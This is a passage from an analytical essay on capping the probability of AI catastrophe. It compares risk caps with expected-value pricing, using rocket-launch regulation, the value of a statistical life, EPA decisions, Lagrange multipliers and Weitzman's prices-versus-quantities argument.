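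Counting risk by series also requires deciding whose acts belong to the series. If a jury has to count the risks taken by other juries, every conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next defendant, until juries can convict only when they are nearly certain of guilt. If each jury counts only its own risks, the standard depends on who is on the jury. Huemer imagines one jury that needs a 95% probability of guilt to convict and another that needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. Even members of the same jury might need different standards, depending on which juries they had served on before.

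AI developers would face the same choice. If the cap counts everyone's risks, a careful newcomer may have to stay out of the market because a reckless rival has used up the limit. If each company counts only its own, two companies at 0.9t each would break the cap by merging, and a company at 1.8t could comply by splitting in two. Huemer's complaint is strongest against a rule of personal conscience, because it is odd for a stranger's conduct yesterday to make an act wrong today. It is weaker against a regulator, since regulators routinely share out a fixed total. Fishing quotas work this way, and there is nothing paradoxical about a boat having to stay in harbour because other boats have filled the quota.

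### Capping the risk to each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that the prohibition protects individuals and depends on what each of them is entitled to object to. As Huemer understands their position, the cap limits the risk to any one person. A justice system can then be permissible even though it is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, because any particular innocent person has only a small chance of being punished. Two acts that endanger different people can also be permissible together.

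The argument about combined acts still works when both acts endanger the same person. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer and so perhaps less troubling. For AI catastrophes they are the normal case, since worldwide disasters from two different systems would threaten much the same people.

His main objection is an example called War Options. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and no one may impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on any person. Joe has three ways to end the war, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

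- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% probability of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building that holds 500 people. There is a 10% probability that they are all innocent civilians and a 90% probability that they are all combatants.
- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile.

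The cap forbids only the first. The third is certain to kill a million innocent people, but each of the 10 million at risk has only a 10% chance of dying. If Joe had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, the cap would require him to destroy the city.

A cap on each person's risk gives almost as strange a result for AI. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, and everyone is equally likely to be a victim. If the catastrophe has probability p, each person's risk of dying in it is p/800. A cap of 1 in 10,000 per person would then allow a release with an 8% chance of the catastrophe, or 800,000 expected deaths. The cap per person and the cap per catastrophe are equivalent only for human extinction, which would kill everyone.

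### Ten poisoned pills

Even for a single act by a single agent, people can group the possible bad results in different ways. This matters most for rules that ignore small probabilities. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, uses such a rule to defend lexical priority. He proposes leaving de minimis risks, those small enough to ignore, out of a decision. Someone who ranks lives above any number of headaches can then drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, despite the tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. Once the chance of a death is above the threshold, no number of headaches can outweigh it, so the combined rule works much like a cap.

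Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) shows that a threshold for negligible risk can give conflicting verdicts on the same act, depending on how outcomes are divided. A person has 10 million identical pills and can give one to a friend with a headache. All are painkillers except one, which is deadly. If the threshold is 1 in 5 million, the risk of 1 in 10 million is negligible, and the person may hand over a pill. Suppose instead that ten of the pills are deadly. If "the friend is poisoned" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, and the person must not hand over a pill. If each deadly pill is a separate outcome, each has a negligible probability of 1 in 10 million, and the person may hand one over.

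Grouping only outcomes that are equally bad can make the rule permit a more dangerous gamble and forbid a less dangerous one. Suppose the first deadly pill would kill one person, the second two, the third three and so on. These outcomes are not equally bad, so they stay separate and the person may ignore them all. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible leaves nothing from which to calculate an expected value, because every pill, harmless or deadly, is then an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the person has to ignore them all.

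*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) contains a similar pair of cases. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians but may ignore probabilities below 0.3%. If it went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, which hold 99 and 101 civilians and each have a 0.2% chance of being struck. Doris may therefore test her missile, but Boris must not test his.

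Barrington concludes that a rule should add up every way in which an act might violate a duty, reject the act if the total is too high, and choose among the remaining acts by expected value. This is essentially the revised cap described earlier, and it handles both the pills and the missiles correctly. In this respect a cap is better than a rule that rounds small probabilities down to zero. But the advantage disappears if the developer sets separate caps for engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids, loss of control and so on. With ten such caps, a release could carry a risk of 0.9t under each, for a total of about 9t.

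### Defining negligible risk by abnormality

Lee-Stronach's own remedy is to ignore an outcome if it is improbable enough compared with the most likely outcome of the same act. The most likely outcome is never ignored, so there is always something left to base a decision on. But the result still depends on how outcomes are grouped. Barrington considers an act that is safe with probability 0.998 and violates a duty with probability 0.002, where an outcome is negligible if the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely outcome is below 0.003. The ratio for the violation is about 0.002, so it is negligible. If the safe outcome is divided into two equally likely versions, each has a probability of only 0.499, so the ratio rises to about 0.004 and the violation is no longer negligible.

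Martin Smith proposes to define negligible risks by abnormality instead of probability. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would call for an explanation if it happened. If a sober driver in a sound car kills somebody on a short trip to the pharmacy, there must be some explanation, such as brake failure or a pedestrian running into the road. If somebody takes a random pill from a pile that contains deadly ones and is poisoned, there is nothing to explain. The risk of poisoning is therefore never negligible, even if only one pill in a billion is deadly. Smith still uses probabilities to weigh the outcomes that are not abnormal enough to ignore.

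On this measure, dividing a significant risk into smaller parts cannot make every part negligible. Suppose a visitor without protective equipment spends an hour in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second is about 1 in 4,500, and someone who ignored each of those small chances would ignore the whole risk. But catching the disease in the first second needs no more explanation than catching it at some point during the hour. In general, Smith takes "A or B" to be as abnormal as whichever of the two is less abnormal, so however finely one divides an outcome, at least one of the parts is as normal as the whole. He also proves that beyond some level of detail, further division makes no difference to the verdict.

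Under the same rule, if a catastrophe would be equally abnormal whichever release caused it, a catastrophe from at least one of a million releases is just as abnormal as a catastrophe from one. If the risks are independent and each is 0.9t, a million releases would make the catastrophe practically certain, yet the developer could treat it as negligible. Huemer's two permitted acts would remain permissible together, but only because the risks never add up. Smith admits that his theory can class a probable outcome as negligible and calls this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and points out that people may ignore a negligible risk but don't have to. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson had already objected in 2024 that risks do add up. Smith's *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) argues that a reinterpretation of his theory avoids their criticisms,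 though only to an extent.

Neither remedy helps much with a catastrophe that has never happened. Lee-Stronach's test still needs a probability, and comparing the catastrophe with a safe outcome barely changes the figure when the safe outcome is almost certain. Smith's test needs some idea of what is normal, which people have for a drive to the pharmacy because they have made so many, but which nobody has for a new kind of AI system. One could argue that 10 million deaths would be so unlike anything such systems have done that they would need a great deal of explanation, and are therefore negligible. But then the first disaster of any kind would be negligible. One could also argue that because nobody knows how the system normally behaves, no outcome counts as abnormal and the developer may ignore none of them. The test gives a clearer answer about misuse. If a million strangers have access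 to a system that can help build a biological weapon, and some of them want one, it would take little explanation if one of them succeeded. The developer could not ignore that possibility, however low its estimate of the probability.

### From rocket launches to AI models

American regulators have had to settle some of these questions for rockets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, limits the average number of public casualties expected per launch. Until 2016 the limit was 0.00003 for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) excused the rocket company SpaceX from the debris limit, effective December 2015. Later in 2016, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 0.0001 for all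 the hazards combined.

The three old limits added up to 0.00009, so the new total was slightly higher. More importantly, a low risk from one hazard could now offset a high risk from another. The new rule permits a launch with 0.00003 expected casualties from each hazard, and also one with 0.00006 from debris and none from the others. The old rules allowed the first but not the second, which would have broken the debris limit even though it was safer overall.

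The FAA also counted launch and reentry separately. *14 C.F.R. § 435.35* (2016) allowed 0.0001 expected casualties for a spacecraft's launch and another 0.0001 for its reentry, so a mission with both could carry twice that risk. The same rule limited the risk to any individual to 1 in a million per mission. Having both collective and individual limits avoids the absurdity of War Options. A mission that put 10 million people at a risk of 1 in a million each would satisfy the individual limit, but its 10 expected casualties would be 100,000 times the collective limit.

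However, a limit per launch does not restrict the number of launches. An industry that made ten launches a year at the limit could expect one casualty every thousand years, but with a thousand launches a year it could expect one every ten years. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same figure of 1 in 10,000 per mission, to keep the annual risk to people on the ground at a third of that from conventional aviation. It based this on conditions at the time, so the reasoning would need revising as launches became more frequent.

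A cap on AI catastrophe would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose ten developers each release ten models a year, and each model poses an independent risk only in the year of its release. The table shows what a cap of 1 in 10,000 would allow, depending on what it covers, if everyone used their full allowance.

| The cap covers | Average risk per model | Total risk per year | Total risk over 50 years |
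|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| Each developer's models in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| All developers' models in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The same number can therefore mean anything from a fairly safe half-century to a slightly less than even chance of catastrophe. The choice of unit matters far more than the choice between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 9,000.

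A cap per model would be the easiest to apply, because a developer could check it before each release without knowing what anyone else was doing. But developers often update their models, and somebody would have to decide when an update becomes a new model with a fresh allowance. The cap would also treat a new model that replaces an equally risky one the same as a new model offered alongside it, although only the second adds to the total risk.

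A cap per developer would stop a company from multiplying its allowance by releasing more models, but the total risk allowed would still grow with the number of companies. The cap would also give a small start-up the same allowance as the largest company in the industry, so the total risk may produce much less benefit than it could.

Counting by the year is also difficult, because one release can create risk for many years. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, and the danger may last for as long as anyone has a copy. If the model carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year for 20 years, releasing it carries a total risk of about 0.2%. The regulator could count all of that towards the limit for the year of release, or count each year's share towards that year's limit. In the second case, the risk from past releases might reach a later year's limit before anyone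 had released anything new.

A yearly cap on the whole industry's risk comes closest to what the people at risk care about, since it makes no difference to them which company's model kills them. But they have just as little reason to care whether AI or something else kills them. Pandemics have killed more than 10 million people at least twice since 1918, so the yearly risk of a catastrophe on that scale from all causes is already far above 1 in 10,000. A cap on that total would forbid every release, even one that made pandemics less likely. A regulator could reasonably cap only the risk that AI adds, because it regulates AI, but the reason for doing so is administrative convenience.

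## The exchange rate implied by a binding cap

Whatever a cap covers, refusing a release because of it implies an exchange rate between benefit and risk. When the developer in the first example refused the free download, it gave up 14,000 lives a year to avoid an extra 0.00091 probability of catastrophe, which is about 15.4 million lives per catastrophe. An expected-value maximiser would also have refused if it thought the catastrophe was at least as bad as 15.4 million deaths, but this catastrophe would kill only 10 million people.

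The developer's choice of general release over release only to vetted researchers sets an upper limit on the exchange rate. It accepted an extra 8.9 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe to save 5,800 more lives, or 65.2 million lives per catastrophe. Someone who thought a catastrophe was worse than losing that many lives would have released only to vetted researchers. Any rate between 15.4 million and 65.2 million leads to the developer's choice. The range is wide because the developer had only five options. If it can vary the breadth of its release smoothly, the range shrinks to a single number, the Lagrange multiplier.

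### Turning a limit into a price

Suppose x measures how widely the developer releases its system. As before, B(x) is the benefit, P(x) is the probability of catastrophe and t is the cap. Instead of forbidding risks above t, imagine charging the developer an amount λ (the Greek letter lambda) for each unit of probability above t, and paying it the same amount for each unit below. Its benefit after the charge is

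L(x) = B(x) − λ(P(x) − t)

If λ is too low, the developer will choose a release that breaks the cap. If λ is too high, it will choose one well inside the cap. At the right λ, it stops exactly where the cap would have stopped it. Osborne, in *Optimization with inequality constraints*, part of an online mathematics course for economists, gives the conditions that the best release x* and its λ must satisfy:

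1. B′(x*) = λP′(x*)
2. P(x*) ≤ t
3. λ ≥ 0
4. λ(P(x*) − t) = 0

B′ and P′ are the rates at which benefit and risk grow as the release widens. Economists name the conditions after Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who presented their results in 1950, although William Karush had established similar ones in 1939. The fourth condition, the least obvious, requires a product to be zero, so either λ is zero or the risk is exactly t.

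Suppose first that the cap is slack, meaning that the best release carries less risk than the cap allows. The developer widens the release until going further would add no benefit, so B′(x*) = 0. The cap does not affect this choice, and λ = 0 satisfies all four conditions.

Now suppose the cap binds, so the developer has to stop at risk t while the benefit is still growing. By the first condition, λ = B′(x*)/P′(x*), which is the extra benefit per extra unit of risk where the developer stops. λ can't be negative, since otherwise the developer could gain benefit by taking slightly less risk, and x* would not be its best choice.

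λ is also the developer's gain per unit increase in the cap. Suppose the regulator raises the cap from t to t + d, where d is tiny. The release can widen by d/P′(x*) before its risk reaches the new limit. Each unit of widening brings a benefit of B′(x*), so the developer gains d × B′(x*)/P′(x*), which is λd. If the cap is slack, λ is zero and the developer gains nothing.

Osborne's companion page, *Optimization with an equality constraint*, illustrates this with bribery. A law requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs, and an inspector offers to overlook a small violation of size ε. The firm would pay at most about ελ, the amount its profit would rise. Economists also call λ a shadow price, which the lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* describe as the price a firm would pay for one more unit of a raw material. For a developer with a binding cap, permitted risk takes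 the place of the raw material.

(This calculation needs a choice that varies smoothly. With the original five options, a tiny loosening of the cap would change nothing, so λ would be zero even though the cap rules out the download. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) describes the same oddity for an investor who needs a given probability of being able to repay a loan.)

### The same choice without a cap

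A second developer with no cap, which maximises expected value and counts the loss from a catastrophe as λ, would pick the release with the highest B(x) − λP(x). This formula differs from L(x) only by the constant λt, which doesn't affect the choice.

Hugh Everett proved half of the connection between the two developers in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, published in 1963. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate his main theorem. Applied to the developers, the proof is short:

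1. Let x* be the release with the highest B(x) − λP(x).
2. Suppose some other release had more benefit than x* and no more risk.
3. Its B(x) − λP(x) would then be higher than that of x*, which contradicts the first step.

So if the second developer's preferred release carries a risk of exactly t, it is also the best release under a cap of t. The theorem holds for any benefits and risks, smooth or not.

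The other half starts from a cap and derives a price that leads to the same choice. Such a price doesn't always exist, and the exceptions matter for the defence of caps. It does exist in a well-behaved problem, where each widening of the release adds less benefit than the one before and at least as much risk, and where some release lies strictly under the cap. Osborne proves that in such a problem a release is the best the cap allows if and only if it meets the four conditions. The graph of B(x) − λP(x) then has a single peak, and by the first condition it is level at x*, so x* is the peak. At the price λ, no other release does better, including those the cap forbids.

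The two developers then make the same release. A company that adopts a cap to avoid weighing benefits against catastrophe therefore does what a company that weighed them would have done.

Engineers use this equivalence to solve problems with caps. In *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025) plan the motion of mobile robots whose probability of leaving a safe region must stay below a set limit. Their method applies a fixed penalty whenever the robot leaves the region, finds the best way of steering under that penalty, and then adjusts the penalty step by step. They prove that, under an assumption about the robot's dynamics and costs, the best solution with a penalty is exactly as good as the best one under the cap. The user doesn't have to choose the penalty because the algorithm finds it.

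### From dollars per catastrophe to dollars per life

To compare λ with official figures, we can measure benefit in dollars and let the developer choose its annual risk p directly. Suppose the benefit, in billions of dollars a year, is

B(p) = 40 × √(p/0.0001)

The square root makes each further bit of risk less rewarding than the last. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 the benefit is $40 billion a year, and doubling it would take four times the risk. The benefit grows with risk at the rate

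B′(p) = $200 trillion × √(0.0001/p)

At the developer's cap of 1 in 10,000, λ is therefore $200 trillion per catastrophe. This means that the developer gives up about $200 million a year by not loosening the cap by one in a million. Since the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, λ comes to $20 million per life.

The table shows what happens if an expected-value maximiser with no cap counts the catastrophe as a loss of $200 trillion. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

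| Annual risk | Benefit | Risk times $200 trillion | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 in 10,000 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.25 in 10,000 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The last column peaks at 1 in 10,000, the risk that the cap would have imposed.

If the cap were 1 in a million, the benefit would fall to $4 billion a year and λ would rise to $2,000 trillion, or $200 million per life. The developer would then give up ten times as much to avoid each expected death. At 1 in 10 billion the rate would be $20 billion per life, and it grows without limit as the cap approaches zero. A cap of zero is lexical priority. A positive cap is therefore intermediate between lexical priority and expected-value reasoning, but in this example each one also corresponds to expected-value reasoning with a particular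 loss assigned to the catastrophe.

Governments have a standard figure for comparison, the value of a statistical life. In the Federal Register (2026), the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission defines it as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. The Commission's notice also cites an upper bound of roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars from the Office of Management and Budget.

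A cap of 1 in 10,000 thus implies a value about 40% above the Department of Transportation's, and a cap of 1 in a million implies one 14 times as high. The cap that would match the Department's figure is about 1 in 5,000. This doesn't settle which cap is right. People might reasonably pay more per life to prevent 10 million deaths at once than to prevent the same number one at a time. A catastrophe would also destroy much besides lives, and part of the $200 trillion could be for that. But anyone who defends a cap of 1 in a million for this project now has a factor of 14 to explain. (Some economists work in the opposite direction, from the value of a life to a tolerable level of AI risk, as discussed later.)

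### One cap, many rates

The $20 million figure depends on the project as well as the cap. Suppose the developer discovers that its system would bring twice the benefit it expected at every level of risk. The cap is still 1 in 10,000 and a catastrophe would still kill 10 million people, but λ doubles to $400 trillion, or $40 million per life. The developer now gives up twice as much to avoid each expected death, although nothing about the potential victims has changed.

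Suppose the developer has a second project, with the same possible catastrophe but a quarter of the original benefit, or $10 billion a year at the cap. The rate for this project is $50 trillion per catastrophe, or $5 million per life. If the developer used the Department of Transportation's figure for both projects, the cap would be too strict for the first, whose risk could rise to about 2 in 10,000, and too loose for the second, whose risk would have to fall to about 1 in 81,000.

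Two projects with the same total benefit can also have different rates, because λ depends on how fast the benefit is still growing at the cap. Suppose a third project, like the first, brings $40 billion a year at the cap, but its benefit grows with the tenth root of the risk instead of the square root. Most of that benefit is available at a small fraction of the risk, so the last bit of risk adds little, and the rate is only $4 million per life.

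If a project's benefit stopped growing once the probability of catastrophe reached half the cap, λ would be zero. The developer would then not spend even a penny to make the project safer, as in Bordley and Pollock's example of the design that never fails.

The revised cap, which subtracts expected deaths from benefits, removes the lowest rates. Suppose the developer subtracts $14.2 million for each expected death. The second project then stops at a risk of about 1 in 81,000, where its rate is $14.2 million instead of $5 million. The first project still stops at the cap, where its rate is $20 million. The developer's stated value of a life accounts for $14.2 million of this, and the cap adds the other $5.8 million.

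Government agencies generally try to value everyone's life at the same figure. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that, for some of its calculations, valued the lives of people under 18 at twice those of adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because other agencies didn't make this distinction. It also objected to the arbitrary "cliff" this created, since the value of reducing a person's risk would halve on their 18th birthday. A developer with a uniform cap is inconsistent in a stranger way, because it values the same people's lives at $20 million or $5 million depending on which of its projects puts them at risk.

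### What regulators have paid

Environmental regulation has real examples of such differences, although the limits there concern cancer risks to individuals. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) estimated the values implicit in U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decisions. For 40 sources of cancer-causing air pollution, they compared the options the EPA had considered and estimated how strongly its choices depended on cost and on the number of cancer cases avoided. The ratio of the two effects gives the highest cost the EPA would accept to avoid one case.

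The implied figure was $16 million, in 1989 dollars, before 1987, when a federal court ruled that the EPA had to bring risks down to an acceptable level before it could consider cost. In later decisions the figure was $194 million, twelve times as high. The sample is small, and the later decisions are also consistent with the EPA having given cost no weight at all. Either way, putting acceptable risk ahead of cost greatly raised the amount the EPA was in effect willing to pay.

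Two of the later decisions are hard to reconcile with any single price per cancer case avoided. In 1989 the EPA chose a control for underground uranium mines that avoided 0.55 cases a year for $400,000 a year. It turned down a stricter option that would have avoided another 0.15 cases a year for another $400,000, or about $2.7 million per case. In 1990 it chose a control on benzene waste that also avoided 0.55 cases a year but cost $98.3 million a year, or about $179 million per case.

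The EPA's cleanups of toxic waste sites under its Superfund programme varied just as widely. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* summarises a study of 150 sites by Hamilton and Viscusi. The average cost was $3 million per cancer case avoided, but at 101 of the 145 sites where cleanup would avoid any cancer, the cost was over $100 million per case. Hamilton and Viscusi put this down partly to the EPA's focus on the risk to an individual exposed at the site rather than the number of cases expected in the surrounding population. People lived on only 14 of the 150 sites.

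### Moving risk between projects

When rates differ, the developer can earn more at the same total risk by moving risk from one project to another. Take the first two projects again, each at its cap of 1 in 10,000. Together they bring in $50 billion a year at a total risk of about 2 in 10,000, ignoring the tiny chance of both catastrophes in the same year. If the developer cuts the second project's risk by one in a million and adds that risk to the first, it loses about $50 million a year on the second project and gains about $200 million on the first. It is then about $150 million a year better off, with the total risk unchanged.

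The developer should continue until the two rates are equal. Let a be the risk of the first project and b the risk of the second, both as multiples of the cap. In billions of dollars per unit of a or b, the rates are equal when

20/√a = 5/√b

which makes a equal to 16b. Since a and b add up to 2, a is about 1.88 and b about 0.12. The first project then brings in $54.9 billion a year and the second $3.4 billion, for a joint benefit of about $58.3 billion. Both have a rate of $14.6 million per life. The developer has gained $8.3 billion a year at no extra risk, but the first project now has nearly twice the risk that the cap allows.

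The developer could also shift risk between the projects to save lives instead of making more money. If it chose risks of about 1.38 in 10,000 for the first project and 0.09 in 10,000 for the second, it would still get $50 billion a year. The total risk would fall from 2 in 10,000 to about 1.47 in 10,000, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to about 1,470. The cap forbids this plan too, because the first project is over the limit. In this example, applying the cap to each project leads to about 530 more expected deaths a year and brings no benefit.

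As noted earlier, worldwide AI catastrophes would mostly threaten the same people. If the two catastrophes instead threatened different people, a defender of the cap could reasonably object that the developer was moving danger from one group to another.

A better reply is to replace the two caps with a single cap of 2 in 10,000 on the total. The developer could then divide the risk efficiently, and both projects would have the same rate. But that rate would still depend on what else the developer could do with the risk. If it started a third project as beneficial as the first and divided the same total among all three, the rate would rise from $14.6 million to $20.3 million per life. It would rise because the developer had found another good use for its limited allowance, not because the people at risk had become more valuable.

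To keep the rate constant, the developer would have to fix it directly and let the risk vary. Bordley and Pollock's alternative to caps does something like this by maximising the probability that a design both works safely and meets its target. If the two kinds of success are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. A design that is 1% less likely to work safely then has to be about 1% more likely to meet the target to score as well, whichever product is being designed. Bordley and Pollock show that this is the same as solving the capped problem with λ fixed at 1, when both probabilities are on a logarithmic scale.

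A developer with a binding cap fixes the risk of catastrophe, so the rate at which it trades benefit against that risk depends on how lucrative its projects happen to be. The developer could reply that it never meant to put a value on anyone's life and that λ is only a by-product of its rule. It would still need to explain why it would give up $20 million to avoid an expected death in one project and only $5 million in another.

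## When a cap differs from a price on risk

A cap and a price lead to the same choice when each widening of the release adds less benefit than the one before and at least as much risk. But a developer often has only a few ways to release a system. If the most dangerous one also offers the most benefit per unit of risk, a cap can lead to a choice that no price would produce.

### A choice that fits no price

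Suppose the developer has three options, with t still 1 in 10,000.

| Release | Probability of catastrophe, per year | Lives saved, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 0.5t | 3,000 |
| Open | 2t | 20,000 |

The cap rules out the open release, so the developer makes the limited one. A second developer has no cap and counts a catastrophe as a loss of λ lives. For this developer, λt is the charge for taking exactly as much risk as the cap would allow. Measured in thousands of lives, it must meet two conditions if the second developer is to make the limited release as well:

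1. The limited release is at least as good as none if 3 − 0.5λt ≥ 0, so λt can be at most 6.
2. The limited release is at least as good as the open one if 3 − 0.5λt ≥ 20 − 2λt, so λt must be at least 11.3.

No number meets both conditions, because the catastrophe would have to be no worse than losing 60 million lives and also at least as bad as losing 113 million. In the first example, a range of rates could explain the developer's choice, but here no rate can. The second developer makes the open release if λt is below 10 and releases nothing if it is above 10.

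The limited release loses at every price because it saves too few lives for the risk it adds. It saves 3,000 lives for a risk of half of t, whereas accepting another one and a half t would save 17,000 more. A system that becomes more useful as more people build on it could easily have this pattern. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), notes that when returns increase in this way, there may be no price at which a producer would choose a given level of output. He adds that increasing returns are sometimes the reason for regulating an activity.

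Investors can run into the same problem. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers an investor who wants the highest expected wealth for a given limit on the probability of ruin. In his example, three mixtures of two risky assets are worth considering. Their probabilities of ruin are 35%, 55% and 75%, and their expected wealth is 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor with a cap of 60% would choose the middle one. But moving from the safest mixture to the middle one adds 0.08 to expected wealth for 20 percentage points of risk, and moving to the riskiest adds 0.15 for another 20. Any price on ruin low enough to justify the first move also justifies the second.

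### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how far pricing falls short of reproducing a cap. It is the difference between the best result under a constraint and the best bound that pricing the constraint can give.

The bound comes from the formula that charges the developer λ for each unit of risk above t and credits λ for each unit below. The charge never lowers the benefit of a release that satisfies the cap. The highest benefit after the charge, among all three options, is therefore a ceiling on what the developer can achieve under the cap. The table gives this ceiling at several prices, in thousands of lives a year.

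| λt | None, after charge | Limited, after charge | Open, after charge | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 11.3 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 10.5 | 5 | 15 |

The lowest ceiling is 10,000 lives a year, at a λt of 10. The developer saves 3,000 under the cap, so the duality gap is 7,000.

A lottery closes the gap. If the developer tosses a coin and makes the open release on heads and none on tails, the overall risk is exactly t and the average benefit is 10,000 lives. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie et al., 2016) proves the general result that the most a planner can gain by randomising equals the duality gap. Its simplest example is a driver who may run a 1% risk of failure and has two routes. One costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, and the other costs 10 and fails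 1.5% of the time. A driver who has to pick one route must take the first, at a cost of 20. Tossing a coin between them lowers the expected cost to 15 at a risk of exactly 1%. The proof also shows that a planner with a single cap never needs to mix more than two plans.

A graph with risk on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis shows why. A lottery between two options can give any point on the straight line between them, so lotteries fill in any dent in the upper edge of the set of options. An expected-value maximiser with a fixed price on risk also compares options along straight lines, and so never chooses one that lies in a dent. The limited release lies in a dent, because the developer could make the open release with a probability of one in four, which would carry the same risk of 0.5t and save 5,000 lives on average instead of 3,000.

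A duality gap doesn't always mean that no price leads to the same choice as the cap. The five releases in the first example also have a gap, of about 154 lives a year, because release to the general public leaves a tenth of the allowed risk unused and a lottery could use it up. But a price of 20 million lives per catastrophe still leads to the same release as the cap.

Arzac proposes that an investor work out the best portfolio for every possible cap, then discard any that a mixture of two others would beat, even if that mixture isn't available. He notes that Everett, whose theorem connects caps and prices, wanted to find such solutions rather than exclude them. When returns follow a normal distribution and average returns are above the level of ruin, there are no such solutions, and every cap gives a portfolio that some price would also give.

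A defender of caps can reject the lottery because, as an earlier example showed, it is strange to toss a coin over a release that the cap forbids. The limited release is then the developer's best option, and no expected-value maximiser with a fixed price on catastrophe would choose it. The cap therefore differs from expected-value reasoning with an unstated price. But this difference is hard to count in the cap's favour, because the developer accepts some extra risk for a gain of 60 million lives per catastrophe and then refuses more for a gain of 113 million.

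### What each rule holds fixed

Even in a well-behaved problem, a cap and a price that allow the same risk stop doing so when conditions change. For the earlier project worth $40 billion a year, a cap of 1 in 10,000 matched a price of $200 trillion per catastrophe. If the project turns out to be twice as productive, a developer under the cap keeps its risk at 1 in 10,000 and its implied price per catastrophe doubles, while a developer under the price raises its risk to 4 in 10,000. If the project turns out to be a quarter as productive, the developer under the price cuts its risk to 1 in 160,000, while the developer under the cap stays at 1 in 10,000.

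Whether a cap or a price works better depends on what the person setting it doesn't know. Weitzman compares a planner who orders a firm to produce a fixed quantity with one who names a price and lets the firm decide how much to produce. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods give the same result. When the firm knows its own costs better than the planner does, it can adjust its output to them only if it faces a price.

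Here the good being produced is safety, meaning a lower probability of catastrophe. Its cost is the benefit the developer gives up by releasing less widely. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²S″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

where σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the marginal cost of safety. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as safety increases, and S″ is how fast the marginal value of safety changes. C″ is positive, and S″ is normally negative, because each further bit of safety is worth less than the last. The sign of Δ is the sign of S″ + C″. A quantity is better only if the value of safety curves more sharply than its cost.

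If the harm from a catastrophe is fixed, expected harm is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe. Reducing the risk from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 prevents as much expected harm as reducing it from 1 in 10,000 to zero. S″ is therefore zero, and Δ is σ²/(2C″), which is positive whenever the planner is unsure about costs. Weitzman says of such cases that "it would be foolish to name quantities".

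Suppose a regulator must set a rule before anyone knows how productive the project will be. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the project is equally likely to bring in $20 billion or $60 billion a year, and in both cases the benefit grows with the square root of the risk. A catastrophe would cost $200 trillion. The best single cap is 1 in 10,000, and the best single price is $200 trillion. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

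| Project and rule | Annual risk | Benefit | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing, cap | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Disappointing, price | 0.25 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Lucrative, cap | 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Lucrative, price | 2.25 in 10,000 | 90 | 45 | 45 |

The price gives $25 billion a year on average and the cap gives $20 billion. Weitzman's formula, which here reduces to σ²/(2C″), gives the same $5 billion difference. Measured per 1 in 10,000 of risk, the marginal cost of safety at the cap is either $10 billion or $30 billion, so its variance, σ², is 100. The slope of marginal cost, C″, is 10, and 100/(2 × 10) is 5.

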